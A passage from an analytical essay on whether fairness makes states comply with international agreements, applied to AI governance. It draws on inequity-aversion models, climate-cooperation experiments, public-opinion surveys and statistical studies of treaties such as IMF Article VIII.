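That conclusion fails if the weaker state minds being behind. In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a model in which some people are purely selfish and others will give up money to reduce inequality between themselves and others. In a later reply to critics, Fehr and Schmidt explained that they had wanted a simple theory with testable predictions. With *a* and *b* in place of their Greek letters, party *i* has the following level of satisfaction:

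*Uᵢ* = *xᵢ* − [*aᵢ* / (*n* − 1)] × Σ max(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*, 0) − [*bᵢ* / (*n* − 1)] × Σ max(*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*, 0)

- *Uᵢ* is party *i*'s satisfaction with the outcome, and *xᵢ* is its own material gain.
- *xⱼ* is the gain of another party *j*, and *n* is the number of parties.
- Σ means adding up the results for every party other than *i*, and max(…, 0) means counting a gap if it is positive and ignoring it otherwise.
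- *aᵢ* is the envy weight, which measures how much party *i* dislikes being behind.
- *bᵢ* measures how much it dislikes being ahead. This weight is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than *aᵢ*.

Dividing by *n* − 1 averages the totals, so the effect of inequality doesn't automatically grow with the number of parties. A player with an envy weight of 1 would give up one dollar to take two dollars from someone richer.

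Suppose a strong state gains 10 and a weak state gains 4 if both comply with an agreement, and each gains 3 if the agreement fails. If the weak state subtracts *a* from its gain for each unit it is behind, complying is worth 4 − 6*a* to it, so it defects once *a* exceeds 1/6. If the strong state transfers 1 unit, the gains become 9 and 5. Complying is then worth 5 − 4*a* to the weak state, which defects only if *a* exceeds 1/2. The transfer makes compliance more attractive to the weak state by raising its gain by 1 and narrowing the gap by 2.

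Bargaining experiments give some idea of how demanding these limits are. Fehr and Schmidt's rough summary of them has 30% of people with an envy weight of 0, 30% with 0.5, 30% with 1 and 10% with 4. If weak states had the same mix of preferences and complied when indifferent, a completely selfish strong state that didn't know which kind it faced could expect the following:

| Transfer | Strong state's gain if both comply | Weak state's gain if both comply | Highest envy weight that still complies | Chance of compliance | Strong state's expected gain |
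|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 1/6 | 30% | 5.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 1/2 | 60% | 6.6 |
| 1.67 | 8.33 | 5.67 | 1 | 90% | 7.8 |
| 2.56 | 7.44 | 6.56 | 4 | 100% | 7.4 |

The selfish state does best by transferring about 1.67 units, even though the weak state would gain from the agreement without any transfer. The selfish state would transfer money out of its own dislike of inequality only if its *b* were above 1/2.

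The result depends on what each state gets if the agreement fails. In this case, failure closes the gap between them. If failure instead left the strong state with 9 and the weak state with 3, the gap would be 6 with or without the agreement, and even a very envious weak state would comply to gain the extra unit. Fehr and Schmidt find the same pattern in competitive markets, where fairness stops mattering if no competitor can force a more equal result by destroying some of the gains. China could make a compute limit almost worthless to the United States by refusing to comply. Barbados could not, so equally strong resentment there would affect the outcome much less.

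Envy can also support compliance when parties can punish one another. Without punishment, parties who hate being behind stop contributing to a common effort once others free-ride. If they can punish free-riders at little enough loss to themselves, they will, and a single such party can be enough to keep everyone contributing. Fehr and Schmidt expected cooperation to be harder when some parties value the common effort more than others, and impossible even with punishment if the differences were large enough. This is worrying for AI because the parties are very unequal.

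### Whether a state can be envious

Fehr and Schmidt wrote about individuals in experiments, but a state has no single mind that can feel envy. A leader might feel slighted by a rival's gains, voters might punish a leader who accepted a humiliating deal, or ministries might disagree. Chayes and Chayes describe how the State Department drafted the American position on one ozone convention, and how eight other government bodies and a cabinet-level council then had to clear it. A trade ministry might accept the 4 units while a defence ministry thought only about the gap of 6. The state's envy weight would then depend on which ministry won, and it could change after an election. Chayes and Chayes add that developing countries with few officials may rely more on the judgement of their representatives at the talks, so the formula may fit a small delegation better than a large bureaucracy.

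A refusal that looks like envy may also be ordinary bargaining. If the weak state turns down 4 and takes 3, it loses 1 unit in the first year. If its refusal then wins the transfer in every later year, it breaks even in the second year and profits from the third. An observer could distinguish the two motives when no further negotiation is possible, since a bargainer should then accept 4 and a sufficiently envious state should still refuse.

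Fear of future weakness is harder to rule out. Suppose the weak state feels no envy but expects to lose a fifth of a unit later, through military pressure or lost markets, for every unit of its rival's lead. It then values the agreement at 4 − 6 × 0.2, or 2.8, and refuses. An envy weight of 0.2 would give the same result. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that states may be unwilling to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage. Better verification would reduce that fear but would not affect a lead that the agreement itself allowed.

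The formula also has no term for procedure. Fehr and Schmidt chose not to model intentions explicitly, so a 10–4 division gets the same score whether the weak state helped write it or the strong state imposed it. Franck and governments such as that of Barbados consider this difference central.

### Joining, complying and staying

A state deciding whether to join compares the agreement with what would happen if it didn't sign. Once it has joined, it compares keeping its promise with breaking it while the others keep theirs. Suppose the weak state still gets 4 from complying and 3 if the agreement fails, but could get 5 by secretly cheating. A state with no envy would join because 4 is more than 3, and then cheat because 5 is more than 4. If being caught took away 2 units, it would comply only if the chance of detection were above one half.

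Fairer terms don't necessarily reduce the temptation to cheat. If the weak state receives a transfer of 1 unit whether or not it complies, its payoff rises to 5 for complying and 6 for cheating, so it still gains 1 unit by cheating. If it loses the transfer by cheating, both options are worth 5, and even a small risk of detection makes compliance the better choice. Unconditional help can therefore bring a state into an agreement without making it more likely to comply, unless the state lacked the capacity to comply.

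A state may also join an agreement and later leave because the gains have changed. A state with an envy weight of 1/4 would join an agreement that gave it 4 and its rival 6, since it would value the agreement at 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, more than the 3 it would get without one. If the rival's gain later grew to 10, the state would value the agreement at only 2.5 and would leave, even though its own gain had not fallen. AI agreements seem especially vulnerable to this problem because a small lead in capability may grow quickly. Regular renegotiation would help, and Chayes and Chayes observe that lasting treaties usually include ways to adjust the rules without formal amendment.

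### Selection and self-serving bias

The first obstacle to testing these theories is the selection effect, a misleading pattern that arises because the parties who join already meant to comply. Suppose twenty governments receive the same proposal for outside testing. Ten already test models this way, call the proposal fair and join. The other ten would have to change their policies, so they call it unfair and stay out. A researcher would find that every member considers the agreement fair and complies with it, even though neither the agreement nor its perceived fairness changed any government's behavior.

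Selection can also hide a real effect. If fairer terms brought in the other ten governments and half of them complied, the number of compliers would rise from ten to fifteen while the compliance rate fell from 100% to 75%. Someone who looked only at the rate would conclude that fairer terms had reduced compliance. Researchers can avoid this error by estimating what each government would have done without the agreement and by counting the governments that stayed out, but neither is easy.

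Even when every government joins an agreement, self-serving bias can make it hard to tell whether perceived fairness affects compliance. A government that tends to see whatever demands least of it as fair will approve of undemanding agreements, which are also the easiest to keep. Its opinion of an agreement would then predict its compliance very well, but persuading it that a demanding agreement was fair might not change what it did.

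The bias can also affect which standard a government uses to measure inequality. Fehr and Schmidt could treat an equal split as the fair outcome because their subjects entered the laboratory as equals and received their roles at random. States don't start as equals or receive their roles at random. A country with a large lead may regard equal percentage cuts as neutral, while one far behind may regard equal totals as neutral. If researchers choose the standard after seeing what a state did, they can explain any refusal as a response to unfairness. Researchers need to choose the standard beforehand and vary fairness while holding constant what each party must give up. This is much easier in experiments than in studies of real treaties.

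### Predictions that separate the theories

Several of these causes can operate at once. A government may respect a rule, lack the staff to apply it, and fear the consequences of breaking it. The political scientist Beth Simmons points out that scholars who emphasise shared norms do not rule out coercion. But each theory makes at least one prediction that doesn't follow from the others.

| Theory | What it alone predicts | Evidence that would count against it |
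|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (Franck) | A fairer process raises compliance even if every party's costs, gains and risk of punishment stay the same | States comply equally with rules they helped to write and rules that others imposed |
| Capacity (Chayes and Chayes) | Clearer wording, more time and technical help remove most breaches without any threat | Well-equipped states often break clear promises |
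| Enforcement (Downs and colleagues) | As agreements get deeper, compliance falls unless punishment increases, even if the terms are fair | States keep deep promises for years when cheating would pay and nobody could punish it |
| Self-interest (Barrett) | Only a party's own gains and losses matter, so it ignores how much others gain | States give up clear gains because others would gain more |
| Inequity aversion (Fehr and Schmidt) | A weaker party complies more when a stronger one gives something up, even if nobody else receives it | Narrowing the gap has no effect unless the weaker party gets something |

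The worked case illustrates the last prediction. If the strong state accepted 2 units of extra testing costs, its gain would fall to 8 while the weak state's stayed at 4, and the weak state's limit would rise from 1/6 to 1/4 even though it had received nothing. But a state that feared future weakness might respond the same way if the sacrifice made its rival less powerful. Separating envy from fear would require the strong state to give up something with no strategic value, and it is hard to think of much in AI that both sides would agree has none.

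## Laboratory and survey experiments

Experiments can hold the material stakes constant and change only how fair the terms are. Most relevant experiments imitate climate agreements. In laboratory games, participants' choices affect how much money they take home. In survey experiments, researchers describe slightly different agreements or events to different respondents and compare their answers.

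### The collective-risk game

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues published an experiment in which groups paid to avoid a simulated disaster. Six players received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. If it fell short, a random draw determined whether they lost all of that remaining money. Players never got their contributions back, and when a group reached the target, the researchers spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change.

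An equal share is €20, or €2 a round, which leaves each player with €20. If nobody pays and the risk of disaster is 90%, each player can expect to keep only €4, so everyone would gain from reaching the target. But only about half the groups reached it at that risk, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, and most groups in the whole experiment failed. At a risk of 10%, a player who pays nothing can expect to keep €36, so failing to reach the target may just be a sensible gamble. Free-riding and distrust probably explain the failures at 90% better than unfair terms do, since the players started as equals and had the same duty.

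### Unequal starting positions

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added inequality and pledges to this game. They recruited 240 students at a German university and set the risk of disaster at 50%. A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In the equal versions, it paid €2 a round from each player's money. In the unequal versions, it paid €4 a round from three players' money and nothing from the other three's. The "poor" players therefore had €28 left when they began making their own choices, and the "rich" players had €40. Every group had €36 in its fund and needed another €84. In half the groups, players also twice made non-binding pledges about how much they would pay.

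| Starting positions | Groups that reached the target without pledges | Groups that reached it with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made success less likely, and pledges seem to have made up for most of the loss. But each version had only ten groups. If inequality had no effect, a drop at least as large as the one from five successes to two would occur by chance about one time in six. The evidence that pledges helped the unequal groups is a little stronger, but still weak by the usual statistical standards.

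Players kept their pledges almost exactly. For the last three rounds, the average unequal group pledged €32.60 and paid €31.80, while the average equal group pledged €29.60 and paid €30.

It is less clear that resentment made the unequal groups fail. If every player in an unequal group paid €2 in each of the last seven rounds, the rich players would finish with €26 each and the poor players with €14. If nobody paid anything, a rich player could expect €20 on average and a poor player €14. Dividing the remaining cost equally therefore offered poor players no more on average than gambling did. In the equal groups, the same payments would have left each player with €20 rather than an expected €17. The researchers had changed both how fair the terms were and how much the poor players stood to gain, so self-interest could explain the drop in success just as well as a dislike of inequality could.

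Unequal groups succeeded when the rich players' total payments caught up with those of the poor players. In those groups, rich and poor players each paid about €20 over the whole game. All of this was voluntary for the rich players, but only about €8 was voluntary for the poor players. Rich players in successful groups also paid more in the first round in which they could choose how much to pay, an average of €3.17 compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed.

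In the failing groups, the average rich player paid €12.83 over the game and the average poor player paid €18.17. The computer had made the first €12 of each poor player's payments, so once the players could choose, the rich paid about twice as much as the poor. Either side could call the other's contribution too small by choosing which round to count from. The United States and China disagree in the same way over the baseline for a compute limit.

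Later experiments also found uneven effort. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, researchers randomly gave six players between €20 and €60 each, and the poorer players made a disproportionate effort. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate contributions by the poor. These results are compatible with Tavoni and colleagues' findings, because a poor player can give up a large share of a small sum and still leave the group short.

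*When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found that the contributions people considered fair would be too small to solve the problem. The offers in the earlier four-party example fell short too, even though each met an accepted standard.

### Players who create their own danger

A computer assigned the inequality in the game run by Tavoni and colleagues, but rich countries partly caused climate change by becoming rich. Kline, Seltzer and colleagues, in *Differentiated Responsibilities and Prosocial Behavior in Climate Change Mitigation*, added an earlier stage to represent this history. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) describes how it worked with twelve groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could take up to $4 from a common pool. Each dollar taken added 53 cents to the amount the group would later need to prevent a disaster. Taking more also raised the chance of disaster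 if the group fell short, from 17% for groups that took little to 92% for those that took the most. The players then had ten rounds to pay for prevention out of what they had taken.

Players took an average of $31.30 each out of a possible $40, which in a typical group was enough to bring the highest risk. They then contributed an average of 52% of their money, when 53% was needed, and seven of the twelve groups met their target.

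Twelve new groups had exactly the same sums of money, targets and risks, but their players had not taken anything from a pool. They paid in 54% on average, and all twelve groups reached the target. The difference in payments was tiny, and the all-or-nothing target made its effect look large. Still, this is one of the cleaner comparisons in the field because the two sets of groups differed only in their history.

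Unfairness is a plausible reason for the difference, since a player who had shown restraint might resent paying for others' greed. Mistrust is another, because the original players had already watched one another take most of what they could. They may also have been less willing to give up the money because they felt they had earned it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

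In another version, three "old-timers" could take money in every round of the first stage, while three "newcomers", like countries that industrialised late, had to watch for part of it. The old-timers were more generous than players in the equal version, but the newcomers cooperated so much less that they outweighed this generosity. Participants in the United States and China behaved almost identically. The game had no pledges, so it gives no evidence about whether people keep them.

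Kline and colleagues conclude that introducing differentiated responsibilities harmed efforts to prevent the disaster. In their experiment, latecomers had fewer chances to get rich, and the players then had to decide among themselves how to split the cost of prevention, so the result is not evidence against giving poorer countries lighter duties. A rule that charged the earlier players more might have had the opposite effect. For AI, the result is more of a warning about freezes, which would put latecomers in a similar position.

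### Turning down an unfair bill

The ultimatum game is a better test of whether people refuse unfair terms at a cost to themselves. In its simplest form, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. In *What Constitutes Fair Burden Sharing in Climate Change Mitigation?*, Gampfer had players divide the cost of preventing a climate catastrophe. If the responder accepted the proposal, each player paid the agreed share. If not, both risked losing a large part of their money. In one experiment, the players differed in wealth and in how much a catastrophe would cost them. In the other, they first played a game that gave them different records of past emissions.

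Richer players paid more, as did players with higher past emissions. More vulnerable players received worse offers, presumably because proposers knew they had more to lose by refusing, and players who were both poorer and more vulnerable were also more willing to accept bad terms. Still, many vulnerable responders rejected offers that were unfair to them. If those offers would have left them better off than the gamble, they gave up money rather than accept unfairness, which contradicts the theory that a party considers only its own gains and losses. Unequal past emissions also reduced acceptance overall.

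Gampfer's experiments provide fairly direct evidence that unfair terms can discourage people from joining an agreement. They can't show whether people comply afterwards, because players made no pledges and had to pay if they accepted the terms. A government that signed an AI agreement under pressure, by contrast, would still have many chances to delay carrying it out.

The effect may also depend on who does the bargaining. *Fair Is Fair* (2015), by the political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Brian Rathbun, combined a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on European diplomacy between the world wars. It compared "prosocial" people, who care about others' gains as well as their own, with "proself" people, who care mostly about their own. Prosocial bargainers pressed their advantages less hard, which helped some pairs reach agreement. But when a partner kept behaving selfishly,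 they retaliated and began to act like proself bargainers. A delegation that values fairness may therefore be easy to deal with at first but become stubborn once it feels exploited. The experiment tested how people reach agreements, so it does not show whether prosocial people are more likely to keep the agreements they make.

### Why players kept some pledges and broke others

Barrett, the economist who argued that agreements must be self-enforcing, later tested pledges in the laboratory. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, divided 195 students into groups of five. Each student had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily to zero if the group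 contributed all 100.

Once a group had passed 50 chips, one more €1 chip reduced the chance of disaster by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player. With the €0.05 payment included, each player gained €0.45 and the group gained €2.25 in total. But the contributor paid €1 and got back only €0.45. Each player did best by keeping all their chips, even though the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

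Each group chose a target, then its members made pledges and finally contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. The average pledge fell short of the average target in every version, and the average contribution fell short of the average pledge. The six worst groups pledged an average of 74.5 chips and contributed no more than 50. Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but some who pledged a lot gave little too.

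Reviews raised targets and pledges more clearly than they raised contributions. Grading at the end worked best, with groups contributing 19% more than those without a review. This reduced the average probability of disaster from 84% to 62%, but the increase in contributions could have been due to chance. All the players started equal, so inequality can't explain why they broke their pledges. Unfair behaviour did matter, because when some players contributed little in the first stage, others reduced their own contributions in the second.

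The two games give players different reasons to keep a pledge. In the game run by Tavoni and colleagues, reaching €120 secured everyone's remaining money, so a player who expected the others to pay often had good reason to pay too. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a player gained by breaking a pledge whether or not the others kept theirs. An AI agreement would be more like the first game if governments knew the level of capability at which disaster became possible and knew that staying below it would keep everyone safe. At present, companies set their own risk thresholds and nobody knows where the danger begins, so the second game seems closer.

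Other laboratory tests of pledge and review have produced conflicting results. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, found that pledge and review did not improve cooperation, although it could act as a safeguard. Starting with easier tasks did not build greater trust either, which weakens the hope that modest AI promises will naturally lead to demanding ones. However, in an experiment based on a model by the economist Bård Harstad, pledge and review made groups more efficient in every setting tried, perhaps because cooperative players could safely find out whether their partners were too. The effect probably depends on the details of the procedure, which real agreements seldom copy exactly.

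### A quota that fishers believed was democratic

Very few of these games test procedural fairness. One that comes close involved members of democratically run cooperatives who fish for abalone, a valuable shellfish. Andrews and colleagues report that each participant could take up to five imaginary abalone a round from a shared stock, and nobody could see how many any other individual took. Groups took about 18 a round at first and about five by the final round, mainly because the stock was running out.

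The researchers made up a quota of two abalone each and falsely told some groups of fishers that their cooperative had democratically agreed to it. Although each fisher could still take five, these groups kept to about ten a round in total, as the quota allowed, and preserved the stock much better.

This experiment resembles a voluntary commitment more closely than most laboratory games do, because individual cheating was invisible and brought no penalty. It also involved people who manage a real shared resource. But the researchers told no group that an outsider had imposed the same quota, so the result does not show that the supposed vote caused the effect. The fishers may just have needed a sensible number to follow. To test whether a fairer process increases compliance, researchers would have to keep the quota at two and change only who had set it.

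### Measuring self-serving bias

After their game, Tavoni and colleagues asked the players in the unequal groups whether the rich should contribute more. Ninety per cent of the poor players agreed, compared with 62% of the rich. This is clear evidence of self-serving bias, although most of the rich still supported a rule that cost them money. Among the rich players, 75% of those in successful groups agreed and 53% of those in failing groups. A sense of fairness may have led the rich to pay and helped their groups succeed, or, because they answered after playing, those who had paid little may have been justifying what they had done.

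Barrett and Dannenberg measured the bias by asking players to grade themselves as well. In the three versions with reviews, self-grades averaged 1.4, 2.2 and 2.4, while grades from other players averaged 2.1, 3.3 and 3.6 (lower is better), although all players were judging the same behaviour and had seen the same numbers. Players who rated themselves much better than their peers did not behave differently afterwards, so the bias affected their judgements more than their contributions.

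Negotiators also show signs of self-serving bias. In a 2010 study, the economist Andreas Lange and his colleagues asked people around the world who worked on international climate policy how strongly different countries and regions supported various fairness rules. Respondents mostly perceived each region as favouring the rules that would cost it less. Their explanations of why regions appealed to fairness also showed a self-serving bias.

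This survey reached the kind of people who negotiate agreements, which makes it more relevant to governments than a classroom game. But respondents were describing what they thought regions supported, and negotiators may expect the other side to be selfish. The survey also can't separate sincere bias from tactics. *What Is Fair?* (Brick and Visser, 2015) similarly notes that burden-sharing principles reflect different views of fairness but that parties can also use them to legitimise a bargaining position. The difference matters because better evidence or a neutral mediator might correct a sincere bias, but a party will keep making a tactical claim as long as it is useful.

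Ordinary citizens may disagree less than their governments do about how to share climate costs. In surveys in China, Germany and the United States, people ranked the main principles in the same order: responsibility, capacity, equality and sovereignty. However, it is easier to agree on a ranking than on how much each country should pay, and the respondents did not have to pay anything themselves.

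### Public support for climate agreements

In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013), Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve used a conjoint experiment to find out which terms of a climate agreement people care about. Respondents in France, Germany, Britain and the United States chose between invented proposals whose features varied at random, so that the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. Support was higher when an agreement cost less, divided the costs according to a well-known fairness principle, included more countries, and imposed a small sanction on those that missed their targets. These features affected support in much the same way in all four countries.

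The cost to the respondent's household varied separately from the way countries divided the total, so a preference for fair division was not just a preference for paying less. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* likewise reports that earlier research found strong effects from domestic costs, enforcement and other countries' participation. But the study measured respondents' willingness to back an agreement, not their willingness to keep to one once they were paying higher fuel bills.

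Researchers have disagreed about whether voters want other countries to act before their own does. Some earlier experiments suggested that support for costly climate policy hardly depended on what other countries did. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, however, finds that joint action is an important source of public support in the same four countries that Bechtel and Scheve studied. Joint action seems to raise support both because people think a policy will achieve more if other countries adopt it and because they think it fairer to make sacrifices when others do too. Only the second reason is about fairness. The first may be especially strong for AI, since a country that slows its own developers gains little safety if a careless developer elsewhere carries on.

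Joining an agreement can change public opinion. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, reports survey experiments in which Americans were much more supportive of policies to control emissions in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement. The agreement's goals are voluntary, so a promise without legal force can still give a government a reason to act at home. A declaration on AI might have a similar effect if voters heard about it, which is far from certain for a text like the Paris Call.

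### When a government breaks its promise

Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, asked national samples of Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut carbon emissions by 25%. In different versions, the government kept its promise fully, made some progress, or did nothing. The researchers also varied whether foreign countries criticised the government, which countries did so, and how it replied. Respondents then said whether they approved of what the government had done.

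Foreign criticism moved opinion towards compliance mainly when the government had made some progress but fallen short. It had little effect when the government had fully complied or had not tried at all. Tingley and Tomz had expected this pattern because people already tend to disapprove of a government that ignores its promise and see little reason to criticise one that keeps it. Outside critics therefore have the most influence in the doubtful cases in between.

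An apology reduced the effect of the criticism but did not remove it, while defiance had little effect on opinion. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. Democrats and independents responded more than Republicans. A government therefore risks less by breaking a promise if its supporters don't mind foreign disapproval, even if the country as a whole does.

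Many AI commitments would fall into the doubtful middle category. A company might publish a safety framework but omit some of the details it promised, or a government might set up a reporting channel but understaff it. Criticism could have some influence in such cases if outsiders could detect the shortfall. The experiment supports the idea that reputation encourages compliance. But every respondent read about the same pledge, and the experiment did not vary whether its terms were fair, so the results don't show whether voters would excuse a government for breaking an unfair promise. That would be worth testing, because a government accused of breaking an AI agreement would very likely reply that the agreement had been unfair.

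### Public opinion on AI rules

The closest equivalent for AI is a conjoint experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

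| Country | Safety or innovation | Who should write the rules | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
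| Britain | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

Across all seven countries, proposals that aimed at safety had an advantage of 12 percentage points over those that aimed at innovation. International rules had an advantage of only about 3 points over national ones, equivalent to people choosing the international proposal roughly 51 or 52 times out of 100. This advantage was larger for warfare, where one country's choices most obviously affect others.

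Only respondents in China and the United States did not prefer international rules in the survey. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to research on trade and the environment, where opinion reflects a country's competitive position. The pattern could be a mild form of self-serving bias, but respondents may also have different histories with international bodies or trust their own government more. Respondents in India preferred international rules, although their foreign minister defended each nation's right to shape its own AI. The two positions are compatible if international rules leave countries enough freedom to build AI, but the survey did not ask about this.

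None of the proposals specified who would pay, how many countries would join, or what would happen if one of them cheated. A respondent who chose "international level" could have imagined a UN treaty with equal votes or a set of rules written in Washington. The survey therefore shows some public support for international AI rules, but not which terms people would find fair. Experiments that vary burden-sharing, reciprocity or participation in an AI agreement seem to be very rare, if any exist. It would be fairly easy to adapt Bechtel and Scheve's design by asking respondents to compare agreements that cap compute at the same level for every country, cut it by the same percentage everywhere, or freeze it at present levels, with the cost to their own country held constant.

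Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that compliance is more likely when regulation matches public preferences. This is plausible, but they base it on earlier work, including Franck's and Tyler's, and their survey does not test it. Their respondents in the United States preferred safety over innovation, but the government there has taken nearly the opposite position, so public preferences do not always determine policy, let alone compliance.

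### From players and voters to governments

Games let researchers observe how people act instead of asking how they would act. Andrews and colleagues argue that the artificial setting is useful because the researchers designed the incentives and so know what they are. In real negotiations, a minister who refuses an agreement might be responding to unfairness, an election, lobbyists or a secret intelligence report.

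The players in the two pledge experiments were students at one German university, and nobody in Barrett and Dannenberg's game could win more than €38.50. A student who rejects an unfair offer on impulse loses only the price of a meal, while a refusal could cost a government billions, and it has advisers who can argue against acting on impulse. But governments may care more than students about looking weak, since the same rivals will be watching at the next negotiation. It isn't clear whether laboratory experiments overstate or understate the importance of fairness.

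Compliance is also unusually easy to observe in these games. Barrett and Dannenberg's players saw everyone's contributions in the same units, and still broke their pledges. Real climate pledges use several units, and the other parties to an AI agreement would not see a secret training run. The poor compliance in this game therefore gives more cause for worry about AI commitments than the good compliance in Tavoni and colleagues' game gives for reassurance.

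Surveys reach a much wider range of people than games do and can describe a realistic agreement in more detail. Lange's survey included some people who took part in the policy process. But survey respondents have nothing at stake, and public opinion affects compliance only when a government has to worry about it. Tingley and Tomz chose the United States partly because it is a democracy where public opinion influences environmental policy. Their results may apply much less to China, or to a company whose customers have never read its safety framework.

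None of these experiments observed a state keeping or breaking a promise. They give better evidence about joining than about compliance, because rejecting an offer in Gampfer's game is at least similar to refusing to sign. The most promising clue about compliance is the comparison by Kline and colleagues, in which groups with the same money and risks behaved differently because of how they had come to have them. An AI version could give every group the same limit on compute but let only some groups help write it. If players could then secretly exceed the limit over many rounds, the experiment could test whether people are more likely to keep rules they helped write.

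## Statistical studies of agreements and compliance

Statistical studies compare the records of many real states or agreements. Because of the selection effect, researchers have to separate the effects of an agreement from the effects of governments' reasons for joining it.

### A currency rule that governments chose to accept

A country that accepts Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty promises not to restrict ordinary international payments, for example by stopping an importer from buying foreign currency to pay a supplier. Each member decides when to accept and can't formally withdraw afterwards. The promise is legally binding, but the IMF does not directly reward countries for accepting it or punish them for refusing, so it is a useful comparison for voluntary commitments.

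The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the obligation restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for the others. Beth Simmons argued in 2000 that the legal promise caused part of this 50-point gap, because breaking it would damage a government's reputation with investors. She estimated the promise's effect using regression, which compares countries that are alike in other measured ways, such as economic growth and the balance of payments. The estimated effect was largest, at about 27 percentage points, shortly after a country had lifted its restrictions.

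Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that regression can't adjust for what nobody has measured. She compared the problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it and the healthy don't, comparing the two groups' health reveals little about the drug. Similarly, a government that had come to believe in open markets might both lift its restrictions and accept Article VIII. The timing supports her objection. Among future signers, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over about the four years before signing. The IMF also usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions.

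Her correction uses two main relationships:

- tendency to sign = measured factors + *u*
- tendency to restrict payments = measured factors + *e*

Here *u* and *e* stand for everything unmeasured, such as a government's commitment to open markets. If governments with a high *u* tend to have a low *e*, an ordinary regression wrongly attributes the effect of these unmeasured factors to the treaty. Von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 between *u* and *e* among signers, on a scale from −1 to 1. After adjusting for this correlation, she found that the treaty reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that.

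In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied that a treaty can both select willing states and hold them to their promise later, when keeping it becomes inconvenient. They also disputed von Stein's statistics. When they ran her model without the correction for unmeasured factors, the effect one year after a country's last restriction was 16 points, compared with 13 with the correction. Most of the drop from 27 points therefore came from other choices, such as how to account for the time since the last restriction. This weakens her explanation, but it also shows that the original estimate depended heavily on technical decisions.

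Simmons and Hopkins then tried matching, which pairs each signer with a similar country that did not sign. They paired countries that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and were alike in many other ways, including openness to foreign capital, which they treated as a sign of political will. They matched 42 to 47 of the 66 signers.

| Estimate | What it adjusts for | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
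|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | Nothing | 50 points |
| Simmons in 2000 | Measured economic conditions and time since the last restriction | Up to 27 points |
| Von Stein | Also unmeasured reasons for signing | 13 points at first, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Differences between matched countries | 24 points in the year after signing |

The last estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points. It also leaves out about a third of the signers. In one of the matched samples, two thirds of the future signers still had restrictions a year before signing, so the comparison provides little evidence about governments that had changed their policies well in advance. The matched countries could still differ in unmeasured ways.

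The evidence does not settle how much the promise itself mattered. Even the largest adjusted estimate is only about half of the raw gap between signers and non-signers, so the raw comparison greatly exaggerates the treaty's effect. A similar comparison could easily exaggerate the effect of the Paris Call, because some of its signers are companies that already tested their models.

Von Stein still saw a use for Article VIII, because joining can show investors which governments are serious if it requires demanding preparation. AI declarations do this less well, because a government can usually sign one without changing anything first. The Article VIII dispute also relied on yearly records of what non-signers did, and researchers have no such record for AI safety.

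### Fair terms in sixteen peace agreements

Unlike both sides in the Article VIII dispute, Druckman and Albin (2011) measured fairness. Their paper, *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, covers sixteen agreements to end civil wars, signed between 1980 and 1996. Coders checked each text for four principles: equality, proportionality, compensation for past harm, and need. They scored each principle from 0 if it was absent to 2 if the agreement would have been fundamentally different without it. Scores from two coders working separately had a correlation of 0.87, so the method was fairly consistent.

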